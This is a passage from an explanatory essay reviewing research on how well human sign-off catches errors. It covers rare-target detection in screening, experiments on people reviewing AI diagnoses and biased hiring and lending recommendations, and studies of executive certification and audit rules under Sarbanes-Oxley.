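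Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 showing none to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. The later session also differed in taking place outside ordinary clinical work, but using the same images in both settings is unusual for a study in a working hospital. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in newly trained US airport screeners.

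In an earlier experiment, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied how common abnormalities were in sets of chest X-rays and found no significant change in radiologists' accuracy. However, they measured how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones across all possible thresholds for reporting an abnormality, not just at the threshold readers actually used. A reader who becomes more reluctant to report an abnormality can score the same on that measure and still miss more disease.

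In the payoff model, the signer reads less because reading is no longer worth the effort. The radiologists and students probably weren't making that calculation, which makes the problem harder to fix with penalties. A larger penalty might persuade someone to spend longer on each file, but they will still have found nothing wrong in the last 500.

### False weapons in real bags

One remedy is to make errors less rare. Airport security services use software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag then see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let it through see a message that they missed one. These false threats are planted, or "seeded", errors.

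A screener might work for years without seeing a real bomb, but seeding false threats into 1% of bags shows them an apparent threat several times a shift. They also learn immediately when they have missed one, feedback they almost never get with real threats. Their employer can measure each screener's detection rate, though doing this well takes many images. A screener who catches 80% of false threats in the long run will catch between 13 and 19 of the next 20 about 95% of the time, so a month's score may be a poor guide to who needs more training.

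Laboratory evidence suggests that seeding errors can help. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the only method that worked was giving people short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback on every answer. They then kept a better threshold for reporting targets through long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. An airport or an audit firm could copy this by concentrating seeded errors at the start of a shift.

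Schwark and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of feedback from that of the targets by falsely telling people that they had missed some targets. Those people then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport means opening a bag, but in a hospital or a court it may delay a treatment or a search. Whoever designs the seeding has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional error caught.

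Evidence from working airports is weaker because it is hard to find similar checkpoints with and without false images. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although US screeners had worked with false images for years. A checkpoint that uses seeded errors can therefore still fail badly against people who are trying to get past it. The tests don't measure the effect of false images on bag searches, because they involved body scanners and pat-downs as well as bag X-rays.

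Screeners may also learn to recognise the library of false images, or small flaws in how the software inserts them. Realistic errors can be hard to plant in documents too. A misplaced decimal point in an invoice is easy, but a plausible false statement in a search warrant application takes work, and somebody has to make sure the warrant isn't carried out if a judge signs it.

### An hour in the laboratory

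Most of these experiments involve little money. Nobody in the replications by Kristal and colleagues could gain more than $50 by lying. The 21,506 people in the oath experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues evaded £738 of tax in total, about 3p each. An oath that works when so little money is at stake may not work on an executive whose bonus depends on the accounts. Because the participants faced no penalty for lying, the experiment cannot show whether an oath adds anything when lying is already a crime.

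The tasks are also short. Students in Skitka's flight experiment worked for just over an hour, with a break, whereas a signer may approve similar files for years. Wilkins (2019) points out in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. He also notes that in earlier experiments a researcher acting as an authority figure was usually in the room. He had 40 people play a computer game unsupervised with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, which suggests that accountability can work without a supervisor present, but Wilkins calls the result inconclusive.

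Participants in laboratory experiments know that a researcher is watching, which probably inflates their detection rates. It may also hide the benefit of accountability, since the comparison group feels watched too. The mammography study partly avoids this by mixing test cases into nine months of ordinary work. Visual search also differs from most signing because a weapon is visible in the image, while an invented invoice may look like a real one until someone telephones the supplier.

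Field trials would settle some of these doubts. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the oath study, said researchers should identify which effects are robust and then run randomised trials before anyone changes a tax form. Zickfeld and his colleagues were discussing a first trial with a local hospital, to test whether an oath makes people more likely to return borrowed medical equipment.

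## Experiments on people reviewing algorithmic output

Since Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, researchers have run similar tests on doctors, recruiters and bank staff who work with AI. They usually mix wrong recommendations in with right ones and count how often people follow the wrong ones.

### Doctors with a wrong diagnosis in front of them

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and half of the physicians unknowingly received a set with deliberate errors in three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those with the error-free set ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with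 76.1% for those with the flawed set. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians with the flawed set got about 62% of those cases right. Some may never have seen the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

Nobody in the trial above worked without AI, so part of the gap could come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, avoided this problem by running an AI assistant in every consultation but showing its suggestions in only about half. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's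 first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors often made the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestion, so attributing every such match to automation bias would exaggerate the effect.

The assistant helped overall. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though they took 10.7% longer with it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy below the unaided level.

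Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used an AI's own mistakes. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, looked at the AI's answer and its cited sources, and then decided whether to change their own answers. About one AI answer in eight was wrong, judging by the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

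In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the other 25. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have rated its sources generously. Still, a reviewer who checks whether an answer has a supporting citation can easily feel that they have checked the answer itself.

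Intensive-care physicians in London did much better. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians examined mannequins with simulated sepsis and chose doses of two treatments before seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers had made two of the six recommendations unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In one of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change their minds, but rarely succeeded.

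The unsafe doses were extreme, however, and the physicians were under no time pressure. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. Smaller errors are harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors overall, 55% when the rating was four points off but only 29% when it was two points off. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

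*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

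Other image readers were much less suggestible. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-ray images became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and only 4.8 points less accurate after seeing incorrect feedback, although students lost 9.6 points. The participants had made their own diagnosis before seeing the feedback. Festor and colleagues' physicians had also made their own judgment first, which may be one reason they resisted the AI so well, but the size of the AI's errors probably mattered at least as much.

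### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Discrimination is hard for a reviewer to catch because, unlike a wrong diagnosis, which is an error in a single case, it may show up only across many decisions that each look reasonable.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how 528 Americans recruited online chose job candidates. In each of four rounds, people had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two white and two non-white candidates had equally good CVs, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, people favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. They picked a white majority about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. In some conditions, even people who called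 the recommendations poor shifted towards the group that the AI favoured.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was a mistake. An honest manager could have read every CV, found nothing to correct, and signed off on every shortlist.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on professionals, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done on the task that matched their field.

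About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both traits and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, and people followed the fair and generic AIs equally. Those who decided alone had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but not bias over nationality. The generic AI led people to discriminate against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission site, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

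The professionals often disagreed with the AI, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices despite their frequent disagreement with it, which is another reason to be careful about treating override rates as a sign of good review.

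The payment scheme makes the result harder to interpret, because most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely. The generic AI was also more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 91% against 84.5%. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The experiment therefore shows that a plain warning did not stop people from following a discriminatory tool when they could earn more by doing so, but it doesn't show what they would have done without that incentive.

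Reviewers may also follow advice mainly when it fits their own prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) called this selective adherence and tested for it in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made officials more cautious. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

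Dell'Acqua's older experiment on recruiters concerns effort more than prejudice. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications, and gave some of them a better AI than others. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and were less accurate. The effort model predicts this result if people stop checking once errors become rare enough. Recruiters with the worse AI also got better at working with it over time, probably because they had more reason to pay attention.

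### Which remedies work

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's has more support than most remedies for rubber-stamping. In a 199-person experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), participants accepted wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it than when it arrived immediately with an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The result supports these methods as a group more strongly than it supports a forced delay alone.

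*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and finds that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which three of them did not reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had also committed to an answer, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* tested AI as either a first or a second opinion. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points above those with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points above them when it came second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but total scores could hide a difference in how many AI errors the clinicians caught.

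Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose never showing the reviewer the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In simulations using data from ten earlier experiments on skin cancer, faked videos, rearrest and other subjects, this procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice.

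However, the procedure also let more of the AI's mistakes through, and was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice when the AI was wrong. Suppose two people each have a 70% chance, independently, of choosing correctly between two answers. A wrong AI answer is rejected only if both people are right, which happens 49% of the time, while a right one is kept if either person agrees with it, which happens 91% of the time. The AI in these experiments was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

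That is a bad trade-off for a sign-off meant to catch rare but dangerous errors. An organisation could instead investigate every disagreement, so that a second opinion couldn't cancel the first person's independent answer. Either approach needs more staff time. The simulated procedure required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

Explanations only sometimes help people catch an algorithm's errors. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers only when checking with the explanation took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *AI Consilium* (2026) discusses a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. Festor and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses and found that physicians looked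 more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but looked no more at the explanations beside the unsafe ones.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The screen showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is useful, but unwarranted confidence could lead a signer to stop checking too soon.

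Making corrections easier may help more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Many approval screens also make correction harder, since accepting takes one click and any other response means filling in a form.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to counter automation bias, the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness did little to help the Joint Research Centre's participants, and the physicians in Pakistan made errors despite their 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the physicians might have done even worse without the training.

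Expertise in the work itself seems to protect people better, though not reliably. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with only 20 breast-imaging residents, also found that those with more training were much less likely to be swayed. Experience with a faulty AI may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians feedback on fictitious patients whom an AI had misclassified, but the physicians struggled to learn from it that the AI was wrong.

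Displaying the AI's confidence can help people decide when to trust it, but in an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), knowing better when to trust it did not make people's decisions more accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI lab at Harvard, found that AI helped most when clinicians were unsure and the AI was confident, and that uncertain AI recommendations made performance worse.

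The best evidence on accountability still comes from the flight-simulator experiments. Accountability reduced errors among students, but imposing it on professional pilots made no significant difference.

### When the machine is better than the reviewer

A reviewer who becomes more sceptical will reject more of the AI's correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones. If the AI is usually right and the reviewer is often wrong, the final decisions can get worse.

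*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Rajpurkar's team studied 227 radiologists and found that their AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure. Giving the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

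*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest current evidence. It reviews 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents having done most of the searching and data extraction. People working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments, and many experiments involved writing or other joint work rather than review.

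An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, separated the experiments by whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the human was better, the two together outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in a JAMA essay that human correction is likely to make strong medical AI worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of the four have business interests in AI, and that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Many of the trials also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed, so AI probably outperforms humans more often now than these averages suggest.

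But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and sign-off rules usually exist because some mistakes are much worse than others. With *e* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, suppose that a missed error does *K* times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If reviewers always fix the errors they catch, review does more good than harm when

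*e* × *d* × *K* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The table applies this to two of the experiments and shows how common errors must be before review is worthwhile, not counting the reviewer's time.

| Reviewers | Both mistakes equally harmful | Missed error 10 times worse | Missed error 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues' physicians | 26% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| *EduPanel*'s experts | 19% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

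If all mistakes matter equally, neither group should review an AI that is right 90% of the time. If missing an error is 100 times worse than rejecting a correct output, both should review even one that is right 99% of the time. That ratio is plausible in intensive care, where a physician who stops a safe dose may give another safe dose, while an extreme overdose could kill. It is much less plausible for rating a teaching video. These figures are rough, because both *d* and *f* would probably fall if errors became rarer, as they do in visual searches when targets are rare.

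Another option is to send people only some of the cases. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this is a correlation across experiments and may have other causes. Rajpurkar proposes letting AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure themselves. This would focus their attention where the AI most needs help, but no human would look at the scans on which the AI is confident and wrong.

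## Financial reporting before and after signatures were required

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, executives and auditors can lose their careers over an error. When a law starts to require their signatures, researchers can compare the accounts from before and after. The best-known such law is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It required executives to certify their companies' accounts and auditors to report on the procedures that produce them. Several countries have since required individual auditors to sign audits in their own names.

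### What executives and auditors have to state

Under section 302 of the Act (section 7241 of Title 15), executives certify, "based on my knowledge", that the report is not materially false or misleading and that the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition and results. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the routines that keep its records accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. They certify that they have designed the controls so that important information reaches them and have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious flaws in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

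The words "based on my knowledge" protect an honest executive whose subordinates lied. On their own, they would also give executives a reason to know as little as possible. The duty to design controls that bring information to the signer reduces that incentive. An executive who tells staff to withhold bad news cannot truthfully certify that such controls exist, although the instruction may be hard to prove.

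Section 906 requires a second certificate, stating that the report fully complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. It omits the phrase "based on my knowledge", but its criminal penalties apply only to executives who certify a report knowing that it falls short. They face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if they do so wilfully. Section 302 sets no criminal penalty of its own, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, enforces it through civil cases.

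Section 404(a) requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. Management cannot call them effective if it knows of even one material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go uncaught. Section 404(b) then requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion of the controls.

The auditor's opinion requires more than a signature. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the Act created, makes auditors test controls that they would not normally test if they were checking only the accounts. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, quotes one company's audit committee member, who said that auditors' hours spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024. The company's audit fees rose from about $900,000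 to $3 million. A rule like this could improve accounts because of the testing, even if signing the opinion had no effect.

### Comparing with companies the rule left alone

To separate a rule's effect from everything else that changed at the same time, researchers compare the companies it covers with similar ones that it leaves alone. Suppose 10% of companies misstate their accounts in the year before a signature rule and 7% in the year after. Among the companies that the rule doesn't cover, the share falls from 9% to 7% over the same period. Most of the improvement would then have happened anyway, and the better estimate is

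effect = (7 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −1 percentage point

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if they would have moved in parallel without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years and look for anything else that might have affected only one of them.

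The effect of executive certification is hard to isolate by comparing financial reports from before and after it was required. Sarbanes-Oxley applied to almost every US public company at once, and it also created a new audit regulator, tightened the rules on auditors' independence and made the penalties for fraud much heavier. Partner signatures and the auditor's opinion on controls are easier to study because those rules started on different dates in different places or exempted some companies.

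### Swearing to the accounts in 2002

One part of the 2002 reforms applied to some companies before others. On 27 June, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of about 950 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or explain in writing why they could not. Most had until 14 August. These reports were already public, so the order could not have made anyone prepare them more carefully, but it might have made executives recheck them and correct any errors they found.

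Several researchers tested whether certification affected share prices. They predicted each share's return on the day of certification from the movement of the whole market, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect of certification. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no reaction. Chang and colleagues (2006) found that companies' shares gained when their executives certified. In *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs*, Hirtle (2003) found an average gain of 0.3% to 0.6% for the 42 bank holding companies under the order.

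The gain came mainly from banks that certified ahead of the deadline. This partly explains the disagreement, since investors who are already sure that a company will certify learn nothing when it does. The banks' gains also varied with how opaque they were, measured for instance by their size and the riskiness of their lending. But the early banks chose to certify early, so the order may only have revealed confidence their executives already had in their figures. Bank shares also tend to rise and fall together, so 42 banks are weaker evidence than 42 unrelated companies would be.

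Hirtle concluded that the requirement gave investors relevant information. That may be right, but share prices measure what investors believe, and nobody outside the company could tell how carefully executives had checked before signing. If investors assumed that executives had checked, prices would rise whether or not they had. The absence of a reaction wouldn't show rubber-stamping either, because executives might have checked carefully and found nothing, as investors expected.

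India's Companies Act 2013 made chief executives and finance chiefs certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. In *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, Shette and Kuntluru (2025) looked for signs of rounding up in the profits that 4,128 companies reported in the two years before and the two years after the Act. A manager whose company has made 19.8 million rupees may be tempted to report 20.1 million because it sounds much better. If many managers do this, too many profit figures will have 0 as their second digit and too few will have 9. Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many kinds of naturally occurring numbers, predicts that about 12% of second digits will be zeros and 8.5% will be nines.

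Before the Act, annual profits showed a statistically significant departure from the predicted pattern, and afterwards they did not. Quarterly profits showed no such improvement. They are a useful comparison because they come from the same companies and managers, in the same economy.

Quarterly accounts are an imperfect comparison. A result that is statistically significant before a change and insignificant after it does not establish that the difference between the two is significant. The Act also changed much else in Indian company law, and some of those changes may have affected annual accounts more than quarterly ones. Even if certification did cause the improvement, it may have done so by making executives less willing to round the figures. They probably knew about the rounding already, since they are the people most likely to want it. Less rounding would be a real benefit, but it would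 not mean that executives had started catching other people's errors.

### Naming the audit partner

Requiring audit partners to sign their own names is closer to a pure test of accountability, because the partners were already supposed to be checking the accounts. In many countries, partners used to sign only the firm's name. The UK made them sign their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013) compared UK audits before and after the change, using companies in the US and other European countries as control groups, and generally found better audits and higher fees. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands adopted a similar rule.

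In the US, audit firms have had to name the partner on a separate form since 31 January 2017. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that in the first year audit quality rose significantly, fees rose too, and companies got their audit reports sooner. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification*, studied the same first year and found almost nothing. (The Li is the same Chan Li who had found gains in the UK.)

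Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the use of control groups. An earlier version of the study by Burke and colleagues compared audits in the first year of naming with those of the year before, without a control group of unaffected companies. Cunningham and colleagues made the same comparison and also found improvements on some measures, although audits seemed to get worse on another. They then added three control groups in turn.

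| Comparison | Why naming should have changed less there | What Cunningham and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Same companies a year earlier | No control group | Two of three main quality measures better, one worse; higher fees |
| US companies that had already named the partner | Shareholders could already find the name | No significant change on eight of nine quality measures; fees up about 4% |
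| US companies whose audit reports came out just before the start date | The rule did not yet apply | No significant change on eight of nine quality measures or in fees |
| UK companies | Partners had signed since 2009 | No significant change on the two quality measures available or in fees |

For the second row, the researchers searched the websites of the 1,500 companies in a large US share index for recordings and transcripts of annual shareholder meetings. In 2016 they found material from 218 companies, 167 of which had named the audit partner. If being identifiable makes partners more careful, these partners should already have been careful, and the new form should have changed their work less than other partners'.

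This comparison assumes that partners feel much the same about being mentioned in a meeting's webcast as about being listed in a public database. If they don't, the new rule also affected the control group, and the comparison will understate its effect. At the companies in the third row, some partners may have started taking more care early, because the PCAOB adopted the rule in December 2015 and those working through the autumn of 2016 knew that they would soon be named. Neither problem seems likely to hide a large improvement from all three comparisons.

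After the rule, companies newly subject to it did seem to improve on one measure, recognising bad news in their profits sooner relative to both US control groups. With nine independent measures and the usual 5% threshold for significance, at least one would appear to change by chance about 37% of the time. Accountants also disagree about whether this measure works.

None of the nine measures records what the partner did. The most widely used is based on accruals, the part of a company's profit that reflects bookkeeping entries rather than cash received or paid. Researchers predict a company's accruals and treat a large gap between the predicted and actual figures, in either direction, as a sign that managers adjusted profits, but an unusual year for the business can produce the same gap. Another measure estimates how likely a company's accounts are to contain a misstatement, based on the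 features of past misstatements. For a third, researchers look for auditors who approved the controls at companies that closely resemble those with material weaknesses, or who reported material weaknesses at companies that closely resemble those without them.

Actual corrections to the accounts would be better evidence, but they come too late for a study of the rule's first year. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, companies announced a correction an average of 786 days after the start of the misstated period.

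The same study would almost certainly have detected an improvement as large as the one reported in the UK, but it could easily have missed one a quarter of that size. Carcello and Li had estimated that signatures reduced abnormal accruals in the UK by about 4.1% of a company's assets. For the US, relative to companies that had already named the partner, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.9% to a rise of 1.4%.

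The rule may have had less to add in the US. American shareholders can bring class actions, which the UK does not allow, and the PCAOB could already punish individual partners. A partner's employer and regulator had always known who led the audit. Accountability has similar diminishing returns in the payoff model. The signer who can find about 6% of the remaining errors in each minute of reading catches almost none when a missed error has a 5% chance of being traced back, about 75% when the chance is 20%, and only about 11 percentage points more when it is 35%.

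Audit firms made roughly this argument before the rule came in, saying that their partners already felt thoroughly accountable. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the first-year evidence supports them.

The US rule was also weaker than the British one. Firms enter the partner's name in a form on the PCAOB's website, up to 35 days after the audit report appears in a company filing, and the partner still signs the report in the firm's name. Steven Harris, a member of the PCAOB's board, had wanted a personal signature and accepted the form as a "compromise". He may have been right, because in a laboratory market a signature reduced misreporting more than naming alone did. Comparing the UK with the US cannot separate the effect of the signature from that of the courts, because the two countries differ in both. The Dutch result is a reason not to put too much weight on the signature.

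Higher fees are also ambiguous, because they may pay for more checking, for checking that protects the partner without improving the accounts, or just for the added risk. The rule's effects could grow over time as investors learn which partners' audits go wrong.

### Making auditors test the controls

Section 404(b) provides the most useful evidence on whether a second signer finds anything, because auditors assess a company's controls after management has already done so. According to a 2011 SEC staff study, auditors' testing generally led companies to disclose control problems that management had not disclosed before, whether because it had missed them or kept quiet about them. Auditors also miss many errors, as later corrections to certified accounts show.

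Congress and the SEC have never applied the requirement to every company. It began in 2004 for companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands (the "public float"). Smaller companies got repeated postponements and then, in 2010, a permanent exemption. Since 2012, most newly listed companies have been exempt for up to five years. Exempt companies still have to assess their own controls and have their accounts audited, so comparing them with non-exempt companies tests the extra check alone.

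Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that companies exempt from having an auditor assess their internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies reported effective controls when their controls were weak, and their failure to fix them reduced operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Investors were also late in marking down these companies' shares, by an estimated $935 million, because the weaknesses had not been disclosed. The legal site freewritings.law (2018) reports the researchers' estimate that about 9.3% of the exempt companies claiming effective controls had weak ones.

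The two costs are of different kinds, so they shouldn't be added together and the $1.65 billion total compared with the $388 million in savings. The $719 million is profit that companies never made. Much of the $935 million is a transfer from people who bought overpriced shares to the people who sold them. That is unfair to the buyers, but it isn't a loss to investors as a whole in the way that lost profit is. The $388 million also leaves out the time that companies' own staff saved.

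The larger uncertainty is which companies had weak controls, because the researchers could not inspect the controls themselves. They used a statistical model to identify companies that resembled those known to have material weaknesses, and treated the riskiest fifth as suspect, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Such companies may perform badly for other reasons that an auditor's opinion would not have fixed.

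McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited reached a much less favourable conclusion about the requirement. They studied companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, comparing those on either side of the $75 million line, and summarised the results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site. A company with a float of $80 million is probably much like one with $70 million, except that it normally needs the auditor's opinion, so any sudden jump in costs or quality at the line is likely to come from the requirement. Companies that complied paid about 50% more in audit fees and had about 25% higher overheads, but their accounts were no more reliable by the measures the team used.

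In this study, the extra audit fees shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about their earlier level from 2011, after regulators began to look harder at how auditors tested controls. That fits the payoff model, if fees are a rough guide to hours worked. But the accounts did not improve as a result, so either the extra hours went into paperwork or the measures were too crude to detect the improvement.

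The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) widened the exemption again, releasing many low-revenue companies from the auditor's opinion, including some with floats of several hundred million dollars. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, revised 2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, compared companies with revenues under the new $100 million limit with those just over it. They found no sign that the newly exempt companies disclosed more material weaknesses, misstated their accounts more often or had more abnormal accruals.

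The first of these measures is the weakest, because if auditors stop looking for material weaknesses, companies may well have more of them without disclosing more. The evidence on misstatements is less affected by this problem, so it is the better reason to take the result seriously.

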